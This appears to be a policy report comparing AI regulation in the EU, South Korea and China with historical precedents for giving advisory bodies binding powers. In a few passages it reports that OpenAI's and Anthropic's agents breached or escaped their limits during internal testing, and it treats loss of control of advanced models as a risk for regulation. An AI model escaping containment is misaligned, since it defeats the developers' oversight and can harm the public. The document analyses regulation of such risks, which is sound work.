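In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their agents' breaches, including whether the agents had harmed any organisation in the EU. On 4 December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although news reports had described this as an investigation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had used only its step 4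 powers and had announced no formal investigation, order or fine under the rules for general-purpose models.

A case against the two companies could fail because the act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the Commission could treat the breaches as failures to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the act covers such failures. The outcome may depend on whether the models were already on the European market when the companies tested them, because the exemption covers testing before release. If the experts are right, the EU has the same gap in its powers over unreleased models that the British parliamentary committee found in Britain.

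Staffing also limits the office. In July it had 145 employees in six teams, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Those two teams together are smaller than the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the office has no budget separate from the Commission's. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can ask the Commission to demand information on the panel's behalf, which gives an advisory body indirect access to step 4.

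Companies have so far mostly chosen to cooperate. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply with the act. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must show its compliance with the act in some other way. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the office to concentrate on the few most capable developers without waiting for a major incident. Four months is too soon to call the office timid, since investigations under other EU digital laws have often taken years.

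### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and added

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Enforcement against general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
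| Ban on "nudification" apps and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), gives a practical reason for the delays. The technical standards, the national authorities and the bodies that would check products were all late, which made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would serve as their contact point.

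The ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks it if it sells a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of a system that lacks reasonable safeguards. People who use AI to make such images also break the ban, whatever the system was for.

The most likely trigger for the ban was Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus, from November 2025, did not include the ban. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By the end of February, governments were commenting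 on a draft that apparently did include the ban, and one warned against duplicating existing law (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The timing fits, but the final law does not name Grok. It refers to the "widespread use" of such systems, and people had been using nudification apps to humiliate women and schoolgirls for several years before Grok was used this way on a large platform.

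The Omnibus resembles the broader pattern, since legislators delayed duties meant to prevent harm and quickly banned something that was already hurting people. But much of the harm that the delayed rules address is already occurring too. Software can already reject a qualified job applicant or overlook someone who is entitled to a benefit, but the victims seldom find out. As with the American miners who died one at a time, whether people could see the harm mattered more than whether it had begun.

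The rules on the most speculative dangers, such as loss of control of an advanced model, also took effect on schedule. The Omnibus extended the AI Office's powers. The office now supervises most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. It has the powers of a product safety authority over all of these, including on-site inspections and periodic penalties. An assistant like Grok would probably fall under the office on both grounds.

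A simpler explanation for the difference is that legislators knew what to forbid. People can recognise a nudification app without a new technical standard, but a company cannot easily prove that its hiring software is fair until somebody specifies how to measure fairness. This is a form of the argument from ignorance, which has real support in this case.

### Why the EU could act before a catastrophe

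The rules on frontier models impose costs mostly on foreign companies. Olson's theory predicts weak resistance in that case, because American developers have money for lobbying but few European employees or voters. The one serious fight over these rules is consistent with that prediction. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing them with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. France had Mistral to protect and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both young companies building their own models. The final act kept the binding rules but let companies use a code of practice to show compliance.

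The Omnibus is a second test of whether legislators listen most to domestic companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The EU eventually postponed only the high-risk rules, which affect manufacturers and employers all over Europe. This is consistent with legislators favoring domestic companies, but they may only have been waiting for standards, since the code of practice for general-purpose models was ready and the standards for high-risk systems were not.

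Britain has no leading general-purpose developer either, yet its government kept putting off a bill, so a shortage of domestic developers is not enough by itself to explain the EU's binding rules. One difference is market size, since a company can threaten to withhold a product from Britain more credibly than from a bloc of about 450 million people. Europe also has many businesses that build products on other companies' models and want to know what they are buying. One of the European Commission's official reasons for regulating these models, given in its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, is that so many other AI systems depend on them. Businesses that build on a model can report its provider to the office through a special channel. In Wilson's terms, some of the benefits were therefore concentrated, which gave the rules organised supporters that most preventive laws lack.

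The treaties explain why the EU acted through a law. Its budget is small compared with a national government's, but it has broad powers to regulate the single market, so rules are often its cheapest tool. Under Article 114, the EU normally removes differences between national laws by adopting a common rule, so companies' demands for uniformity tend to produce regulation. In the United States, a company that wants to avoid a patchwork of state laws can ask Congress to override them without replacing them. But the EU's treaty powers were just as broad in 2021, when the Commission left general-purpose models out of its proposal.

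Earlier scandals help to explain the high-risk rules. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, in some cases after software had marked them as suspicious. The Commission, which had been planning a law since 2019, published its draft three months later. The scandal did not start the process, but it made the danger of automated decisions hard to dismiss. The earlier scandals did not concern loss of control or biological weapons.

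The EU added the rules for general-purpose models while it was negotiating the AI Act. Governments were already discussing such systems in late 2021, but negotiators worked out the detailed provisions after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT had not caused a disaster, but it showed legislators how capable the models had become and made the draft look out of date. By then the Parliament and the governments were committed to passing an AI law, so supporters of rules for frontier models only had to persuade them to include those rules. The American drug bill of 1938 and Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill gave legislators the same opportunity to add provisions to a bill already in progress.

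This last explanation best accounts for the timing, and the foreign ownership of most frontier developers probably best explains why resistance was weak. Another government could not easily copy either condition. But a legislature can keep a broad technology bill in progress and amend it when attention rises, without waiting for a catastrophe.

### Cost, delayed releases and a milder law in South Korea

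Critics say the act makes AI more expensive to build in Europe and slower to arrive there. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it, or 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. The Omnibus acknowledges that the burden turned out heavier than expected. It has extended a simplified form of quality management, once available only to the smallest firms, to all small and medium-sized companies.

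Companies have also delayed or withheld products in the EU. Google released its Bard chatbot there four months later than in Britain and the United States, and in 2024 Meta withheld a new group of models, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Defenders of the act can reply that both decisions came before its rules on general-purpose models applied, and that both companies were in dispute with data protection authorities at the time. European users lose out because models are delayed or withheld more often in the EU than in Britain, but the AI Act can be responsible for only part of this. There is little evidence yet about the effect of enforcement, which began only in August 2026. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic, their next few releases will provide better evidence of that effect.

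South Korea tried to limit these costs while making its rules binding. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in effect since 22 January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content, manage the risks of "high-impact" systems such as those in health care and lending, and take safety measures for the most powerful models. The science ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations, which puts it on step 5. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The EU also left a year between the duties on general-purpose models and their enforcement, but its largest fines could be thousands of times higher. South Korea has several developers of its own, including Naver and LG, and its government wants them to compete with American and Chinese companies. Olson's theory would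 therefore predict a binding law with a nominal penalty there, though this combination could also reflect ordinary caution about a new law.

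## China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI

China began enforcing binding rules on algorithms in March 2022, more than two years before the EU's AI Act entered into force. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, drafted the rules and decides which AI services may open to the public, which puts it on step 5. The CAC is an existing regulator that extended its power to a new technology, not an anticipatory body. It dates from 2014, and its central job has always been to police online content.

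### The rules so far

The table draws mainly on Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* (2024) and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

| In force from | Subject | Main demands on companies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Promote approved content, let users switch off recommendations, avoid unreasonable price discrimination, protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets |
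| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", meaning content that AI creates or alters | Review what users ask for and receive, label content that could mislead, block fake news |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services | Use lawful training data, assess security before release, keep output in line with "core socialist values" |
| September 2025 | Labelling | Put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata |

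When the CAC finds a gap in one set of rules, it issues another narrow set. In 2026 it added rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. Its legal bureau defended them in June as part of a "small, fast, and flexible" approach, according to Trivium China's *CAC pursues “small, fast, flexible” approach to AI regulation* (2026). In July the CAC published draft rules on cyberbullying that cover AI-generated abuse, as Stan (2026) reported in *China drafts cyberbullying rules that reach AI-generated abuse*. In September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil liability for deepfakes, cloned voices and chatbots' false statements, according to Mills's *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (2026).

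### How a chatbot gets permission

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models unsettled American investors in early 2025, went through the CAC's filing system. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, found its first entry in a batch that the CAC published in June 2024, seven months before its best-known model came out. The CAC publishes little more than each algorithm's name, owner and purpose, so the details of DeepSeek's application are not public. But a company in its position has to do the following:

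1. It checks whether the rules apply. They cover services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means every AI service open to the public, including foreign ones.
2. It files its algorithm online with the central CAC. It names a responsible employee, lists its training datasets and uploads a security self-assessment.
3. It makes a second filing with the CAC's provincial office, a duty that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cybersecurity 2026*. This one includes a list of blocked keywords, the rules for annotating training data and a set of test questions.
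4. Officials test the model and discuss the results with the company, sometimes over several rounds.
5. If they are satisfied, the CAC issues a filing number, which the company must display with the model's name.
6. The company reports any later change to its filing within ten working days.

An app that merely calls a model already on file needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

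In October 2023, a standards body proposed numerical thresholds for the tests. Under its draft, less than 4% of the content in any training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many such prompts a model could refuse, so a company could not pass by having its chatbot decline to answer. Sheehan's *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) describes the 90% requirement as still in use, with questions on subjects from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination.

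The 2022 rules require companies to file within ten working days of starting a service, which would only give the government a record of it. After the generative AI rules came out in 2023, officials began to accept filings only once they thought a model was safe enough. In practice, this gave the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) a veto over new chatbots, though nobody had amended the filing rules. Sheehan compares this to licensing, and Pi and colleagues note that the consultations and tests have no explicit basis in law.

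A company that fails the review cannot launch its service. Sheehan reports that some companies waited months for an answer, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. A company that launches anyway risks a forced takedown, a fine or, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. Some app stores have removed apps that lacked a filing number.

Approvals have become much more frequent. The figures below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice of approved services.

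| End of | Generative AI services on file | Average added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 50 |

Another 955 apps had completed the simpler registration. These totals leave out refusals, so the faster pace could mean that companies have learned how to pass, that officials have become more lenient, or that more companies are applying. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify the detailed documents they collect.

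Most of the penalties on record concern published content. By September 2026, a national campaign against the misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items and taken action against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The targets included false information, impersonation and content harmful to children. The CAC also penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026). None of these penalties was for a model with a dangerous capability, such as helping to make a weapon.

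### Why the CAC could act quickly

The CAC's rules are departmental rules, which a ministry or agency issues under authority it already has. They rank below laws but still bind companies. Neither China's legislature, the National People's Congress, nor its cabinet, the State Council, took part in making them, according to Sheehan's *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). The generative AI rules took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

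Unlike the rules on algorithms and generative AI, a comprehensive AI law needs the legislature's approval. Such a law has been in the State Council's plans since 2023, but China had still not enacted one by the autumn of 2026. This contrast suggests that procedure matters even in a one-party state, though the delay may have another cause. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, links it to the government's wish to help Chinese AI companies catch up.

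The CAC also had experience disciplining the same companies. By 2016 China's most popular news app was Toutiao, which used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, replied that algorithms made such editors even more necessary. In April 2018, almost four years before the recommendation rules took effect, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised. As with American nuclear licensing in 1954, the state already controlled much of what the companies could do, so adding a new power over them was easier.

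Companies had few ways to block the rules. The CAC could make a draft binding without a legislative vote, so companies had no pivotal legislator to win over. The government had also just fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, which showed companies the risk of defying it. Shenzhen also pays companies up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) for each algorithm they register, which should give them less reason to resist, according to Olson's theory.

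The state can also pressure AI companies without using AI rules. After DeepSeek's success, officials in its home province reportedly began screening its potential investors, and some of its employees reportedly surrendered their passports. Comparing only formal powers would therefore understate how much more control Beijing has over its developers than Washington or London has over theirs.

### What companies and critics could change

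Sheehan argues that President Xi Jinping and other top leaders set the general direction of China's AI rules but don't dictate them, contrary to the common view. The Cyberspace Administration of China has limited technical expertise and may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single set of rules. It also circulates drafts to other ministries, which can ask for clauses of their own. The ban on using algorithms for unfair competition probably came from the antitrust authority, which signed the final version.

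Journalists and sociologists were responsible for another clause. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of Meituan and Ele.me, which together controlled 98% of China's food delivery market. Their algorithms set such short delivery times that drivers ran red lights. The article, which described one driver's death under a bus, made readers furious. In its draft of August 2021, the CAC told companies to protect workers' pay and rest, and advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the article was the reason. Although public anger could change a rule, the government did not tolerate workers organising to demand one, and police often detained drivers who led strikes.

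Tencent, a technology company with large film and games businesses, influenced the next set of rules. Officials had been planning to regulate "deepfakes" until Tencent's research institute proposed the gentler term "deep synthesis" in 2020. The CAC adopted the term and its broader meaning, which included AI-generated text, so Tencent may have helped bring more of its own products under the rules.

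Critics won their largest concessions on generative AI. The CAC's April 2023 draft required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, although nobody knew how to do this for a model trained on millions of web pages. Companies also had to retrain a model within three months of learning that it produced forbidden content. Scholars discussed the draft publicly and proposed changes, while Baidu, which was testing its own chatbot, lobbied quietly. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* describes how the final version in July softened these demands.

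Economic pressure probably helped the critics. China's economy had grown by about 3% in 2022, more than a fifth of young people in the job market were out of work in June 2023, and the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, signed the final rules directly after the CAC, which the Carnegie Endowment takes as a sign of the commission's growing influence. Companies without a veto could still win concessions because the government needed them to succeed. The concessions lowered the standard companies had to meet but left the CAC's authority intact, whereas sponsors in California and New York gave up some regulatory powers.

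### Whether the rules came before the harm

An opinion article in *China Daily*, a state newspaper, describes the rules as a response to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". This is largely right for the first two sets. Delivery drivers had already died, online shops were charging customers different prices based on their data, and the face-swapping app Zao had caused an outcry in 2019.

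The generative AI rules are more anticipatory. When the CAC published its draft, Baidu's chatbot was still invitation-only, so few of the harms the draft addressed could have happened on a large scale in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the approach "preemptive". As in Europe, the release of ChatGPT prompted the rules.

However, officials mainly wanted to prevent a loss of control over information. The party has long tried to decide which news people see, and a chatbot might give a forbidden answer about Taiwan or the Tiananmen protests. Many people outside the party would not call that a harm. The danger was also familiar to the CAC, which had years of practice in judging online content. Although the rules came early in the technology's development, they addressed an old problem, so they are weaker evidence that governments will grant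 binding powers against a new kind of danger.

### How far the rules reach severe risks

The CAC already receives documents, tests models and withholds approval. It could probably add a test for whether a chatbot helps people build weapons, and refuse those that do, without a new law. At present, however, three features of the system limit its use against severe risks.

The generative AI rules apply to services for the public and exclude internal research and use, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). The rules would therefore not cover an escape during internal testing, like that of OpenAI's agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the regime does not cover agents at all, although Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* lists rules on AI agents among the additions of 2026.

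The 90% test is also unsuited to preventing catastrophes. A model could give unacceptable answers to 200 of 2,000 questions and still pass. A censor may tolerate that, because each bad answer reaches only one user. But one complete answer explaining how to make a pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Finally, most of what China has built specifically for severe risks is advisory.

| Body or document | Purpose | Legal force |
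|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association (2025) | Presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes | Advisory |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, third version 2026) | Sets out risks and precautions, now including agents and open-source models | Guidance |
| Emergency response guidelines (2025) | Advise providers on security incidents | Guidance |
| National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Sets security requirements for generative AI services | Voluntary in form, but the benchmark for approval |
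| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 | Provides for monitoring and assessment of AI risks | Binding |

Sixteen Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments similar to those other developers made in Seoul in 2024. Advice can matter in China. The letter T in the standard's number marks it as a recommendation, but a company that ignores it is unlikely to get a filing number.

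In October 2026 the government proposed a stronger power: export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) says that foreigners could still use Chinese models online, but the state would oversee transfers of the underlying technology. By then, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. If the state can refuse such a registration, it can stop an open-weight release before anyone copies the model, a power the British parliamentary committee found Britain lacked. But the reported aim is to control where Chinese technology goes, so a dangerous model could still meet the criteria for export.

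### Why weak vetoes were not enough

China's generative AI rules suggest that binding power does not always have to wait for a disaster. Companies could not veto the rules, and an agency already had suitable powers. But companies could not have vetoed a rule on loss of control over AI either, and China has so far dealt with that danger mainly through guidance. A government that faces no veto can act early, but it still needs a reason to do so.

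The leadership's priorities, political control and economic growth, seem to explain where China imposes binding rules better than officials' lack of knowledge does. Lack of knowledge may play a part, since officials know how to judge a political answer but have no accepted test for whether an agent will escape. But in April 2023 the CAC was willing to demand accuracy that no company knew how to deliver, because it cared about the subject.

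China largely caught up with the United States while Chinese companies faced the world's most burdensome AI rules, as Sheehan points out in response to the argument that regulation would end the US lead. He credits China's researchers and large technology companies, not the rules, and nobody knows how fast those companies would have moved without the rules. Still, the experience suggests that requiring approval before release need not cripple an industry. It also taught officials about the technology. In 2022 company representatives had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors, but its staff came to understand the technology much better through years of reviewing test results.

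There is no comparable evidence that the rules have made a catastrophe less likely. Counts of filings and deleted posts measure the CAC's activity, and the tests were designed for other dangers. In November 2026 China was preparing standards for AI from development to deployment, partly in case it escapes human control, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The article gives no timetable. If those standards become binding before such an escape causes a disaster, they will be a much better example of anticipatory power than the rules on chatbots.

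## How advisory bodies have acquired binding force

In Britain and the United States, the public bodies that know most about advanced AI can only advise or test by consent. Governments have made advice binding before. Some replaced an investigating office with a regulator, while others left the adviser as it was and attached legal or financial consequences to its findings.

### Investigate first, regulate later

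In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt persuaded Congress to create the Bureau of Corporations, an investigating office in the new Department of Commerce and Labor. Roosevelt thought that large companies were efficient and that publicity would curb their abuses. The bureau could subpoena evidence from most companies that traded across state lines, and the president decided how much of it to publish. It could not order a company to change anything, so it belonged on step 4.

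The bureau was only partly anticipatory. *The Origins of the FTC* (Winerman, 2003) describes a wave of mergers from 1898 to 1902 that absorbed at least 303 firms a year, and 1,208 in 1899. But politicians disagreed about whether the new companies' size was itself harmful, and therefore about what the law should forbid.

Some of the bureau's work had quick results. Recommendations from a 1906 report on the transport of oil went into that year's Hepburn Act on railways, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which replaced the bureau (FTC, 2003). The bureau's investigation of the oil industry also helped the government prosecute Standard Oil.

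Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) binding powers in 1914. Woodrow Wilson had said in the 1912 campaign that Congress should define unfair business practices precisely and punish them as crimes, but the definitions proved hard to write. The House passed a bill for a commission that would only investigate. Wilson then met the lawyer Louis Brandeis and three future commissioners, and backed a stronger commission. The final act let the FTC order companies to stop "unfair methods of competition", a phrase Congress left the agency to interpret. In 1915 the FTC took over the staff and unfinished investigations of the Bureau of Corporations, and the bureau's head became the FTC's first chairman.

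Wilson's change of mind fits the informational theory of delegation, because lawmakers who could not specify the offences gave an agency discretion to identify them. The change is weaker evidence that the bureau's reports persuaded Congress. In Winerman's account, the Supreme Court's 1911 Standard Oil ruling and the 1912 election did much to make the question urgent.

This route is slow. Eleven years passed between the law that founded the bureau and the one that founded the FTC. Until 1938, if a company disobeyed an FTC order, the FTC could only ask a court for an injunction.

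A legislature could convert an AI institute in the same way, and the new regulator would start with staff who had already tested dozens of models. But the Bureau of Corporations could compel evidence from the start, whereas an institute that sees only what companies choose to show it will have a less complete record to pass on. The Bureau's conversion also took eleven years, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

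### A duty to respond, beside a target that binds

British ministers must explain any departure from the Climate Change Committee's advice on carbon budgets, and a budget binds them once Parliament has approved it. The High Court has enforced this twice, ruling the government's plans for meeting its budgets unlawful in July 2022 and May 2024.

Campaigning and party competition, rather than a disaster, led the government to accept this arrangement. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) traces it to a bill that two Friends of the Earth campaigners drafted in early 2005. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader that December, took up the idea to help improve his party's image. Labour, then in government, had resisted legislation but did not want to be the only major party against it. Only five MPs voted against the bill in October 2008. Wilson, the political scientist,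 would have called the campaigners and Cameron political entrepreneurs.

Cameron asked for an independent body that could adjust the targets itself, rather than only advise on them. The Labour government refused to give the body that binding power. Ministers kept the power to set the targets but agreed to be bound by them.

The record is better for the budgets than for the rest of the committee's advice. The British government's *Carbon Budgets* shows that emissions were below the first three limits, by 1%, 14% and 15%. The recession after 2008 and the Covid pandemic helped lower emissions by reducing economic activity. *Carbon Budgets* also shows that ministers set the fifth, sixth and seventh budgets at the level the committee advised.

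The committee also publishes annual recommendations on policy, which the government has to answer but need not accept. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, examined the replies to 592 of these from 2009 to 2020. The government accepted 23%, and hardly any in full. It was nearly five times as likely to accept a recommendation on adapting to climate change if the committee had made it before, so repeating recommendations may help.

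The law is probably not the only reason for the difference. A carbon budget starts 12 years after ministers set it, so most of the cost falls on their successors, whereas a recommendation to subsidise heat pumps costs money now. Dudley and colleagues also measured written acceptance, and a government can accept a proposal without carrying it out. Advice can also have an indirect effect. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, found that politicians used the committee's information to hold the government to account.

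Even a binding target does not guarantee that the government will do enough. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) reported that emissions had halved since 1990 but that the government was "not moving fast enough". The government's plan fell well short of Britain's international commitment to a 68% cut by 2030, and emissions would have to fall almost twice as quickly to meet that commitment. A later Parliament can also remove the obligation. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act, although her party had once asked for a stronger version.

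An AI law could copy the duty to respond almost unchanged. An expert committee would recommend which tests a model must pass before release, and a minister would have to adopt them within, say, 90 days or publish reasons for refusing. The binding target is harder to copy because there is no accepted measure of AI risk comparable to the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in climate policy. Carbon budgets also bind the government and not the companies that emit, so ministers would still need separate powers over AI developers.

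### Conditions on money

The pause in recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s ended with rules from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, rather than a law passed by Congress. The NIH set up an advisory committee on the subject in 1974. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that matched the required laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and prohibited some experiments.

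The NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines by withdrawing grants, although it did not license laboratories. An institution that accepts NIH money for recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all its research of that kind, including projects funded by others. Bills introduced in Congress in 1977 would have covered everyone, but none passed.

The NIH cut some of Martin Cline's federal funding after Cline, a scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the required approval. From 1978 the NIH also relaxed the guidelines several times, as experience suggested that many experiments were safer than scientists had feared. It could do this without waiting for Congress, which made the guidelines the kind of correctable decision that Collingridge recommended.

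A private company with no NIH money could ignore the guidelines, though many companies followed them voluntarily. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory in 1977 by passing an ordinance that applied them to every laboratory in the city.

This weakness matters more for AI, because private investors and customers pay for most frontier models. Grant conditions would mainly apply to universities. Contract conditions would apply to the companies, but a company can refuse the contract. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue earns $200 million of it from the government, refusing a condition on those sales costs it at most 1% of its revenue. A developer would probably accept a condition that an AI institute test every model before it is sold to the government, because testing is cheap, but it probably would not agree never to release a profitable model to anyone else.

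### Powers triggered by harm

American law on commercial spaceflight makes the power to regulate depend on an accident or a dangerous event. The aviation regulator, the FAA, licenses launches and can set rules to protect people on the ground. For the people on board, govinfo's *Title 51—National and Commercial Space Programs* says that safety rules must be "limited to restricting or prohibiting design features or operating practices" that meet one of two conditions:

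- They "have resulted in a serious or fatal injury" during a licensed or permitted commercial human spaceflight.
- They contributed to an unplanned event on such a flight that "posed a high risk" of causing one.

The FAA must also describe the event that justifies each rule. Until the restriction ends, it can publish recommended practices and encourage voluntary standards, which makes it mainly an adviser on passenger safety. Operators must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

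Congress meant this "learning period" to last eight years. It has since postponed the end eight times.

| Law passed | Earliest date for general safety rules |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | December 2012 |
| February 2012 | 1 October 2015 |
| September 2015 | 1 April 2016 |
| November 2015 | 1 October 2023 |
| September 2023 | 1 January 2024 |
| December 2023 | 9 March 2024 |
| March 2024 | 11 May 2024 |
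| May 2024 | 1 January 2025 |
| December 2024 | 1 January 2028 |

The FAA would have gained its full powers in 2012 if Congress had done nothing, but Congress stepped in each time to prevent it. A date written into an AI law may likewise not be enough to bring powers into force.

The companies argue that they need the time. Axios' *Private human spaceflight regulation is up in the air* (2023) quotes Karina Drees, president of an industry group, who warned Congress of rules that "inadvertently freeze development before industry has had time to mature". In an independent assessment ordered by Congress, the RAND Corporation concluded the same year that the learning period should end. The FAA also said it was ready.

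The companies are right that there is little experience to learn from. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts one catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital launches, or 2.8%, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 15%. But the small record also shows how slowly a regulator learns from accidents what to require.

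Only one event has met the statute's conditions: the 2014 crash of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo during a test flight, which killed one crew member and injured another. The FAA issued no new rule, and the crash investigators at the NTSB did not recommend one. The statute permits rules after an accident but does not require them. The FAA estimated in 2023 that it would need about five years to go from convening an industry committee to publishing a final rule.

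A trigger of this kind has a further problem for AI, because people who die in an epidemic that somebody started with an AI model's help will not have agreed to the risk. Space passengers sign a form saying they understand the risk they are taking, which is a fair reason to let them fly in uncertified vehicles.

### Triggers that do not need a victim

The spaceflight law already allows a near miss to justify a rule, so regulators need not wait for a disaster. In a hypothetical industry with ten near misses for every disaster, if companies report every near miss, there is a 10 in 11 chance (91%) that one will activate the power before a disaster does. If they report only one in ten, the chance falls to 50%. A near-miss trigger therefore depends heavily on compulsory reporting. According to the Congressional Research Service, RAND found that space companies may be reluctant to share data on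 mishaps for fear of helping competitors. AI companies have the same reason to withhold such data.

A legislature could instead set the trigger at a measured capability. It might require a licence to publish a model's parameters once two independent laboratories have shown that an equally capable model gives untrained people substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The parties to the ozone treaty similarly agreed in advance how to tighten limits as the evidence changed.

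Such a law should be easier to pass than immediate licensing. A company that says its models are nowhere near the threshold has little ground to object to a rule that applies only above that threshold. Legislators who doubt the danger can also vote for it, since they expect it never to apply.

It is hard to measure whether a model has crossed a legal threshold, because legislators have to choose the test when they know least about the technology, and a developer that controls access to its model can delay the result. The EU avoids part of this problem by using a threshold for computing power, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, as Newsom complained about SB 1047. A better law would name the body that decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, give that body access to the model, and have a rule already drafted that takes effect as soon as the threshold is crossed.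 The spaceflight statute does none of these things for the people on board, since the FAA has to start drafting a rule even after a death.

### Enabling powers and secondary legislation

A legislature can also grant ministers authority now and leave them to write the rules later. The Lords' clause on AI agents in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would work this way. The UK's Climate Change Act already does, because it requires ministers to set each carbon budget by order, which both Houses then have to approve, rather than setting the figures itself.

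Secondary legislation is faster and more flexible than a new act. In 2019 the UK Parliament used it to raise the 2050 emissions target from an 80% cut to net zero. A government that needed new tests for AI agents could introduce them the same way within months.

The objection is that legislators cannot scrutinise rules that do not yet exist, and get little chance to do so later. Parliament can approve or reject an order of this kind but normally cannot amend it. Philip Dunne, who chaired the Commons environmental audit committee, records in *How should Parliament handle the Seventh Carbon Budget* (2024) that the order setting the sixth carbon budget received 17 minutes of debate in a Commons committee in 2021. Neither House held a counted vote. Ministers did not have to publish their detailed plan for meeting the budget until after Parliament had approved it.

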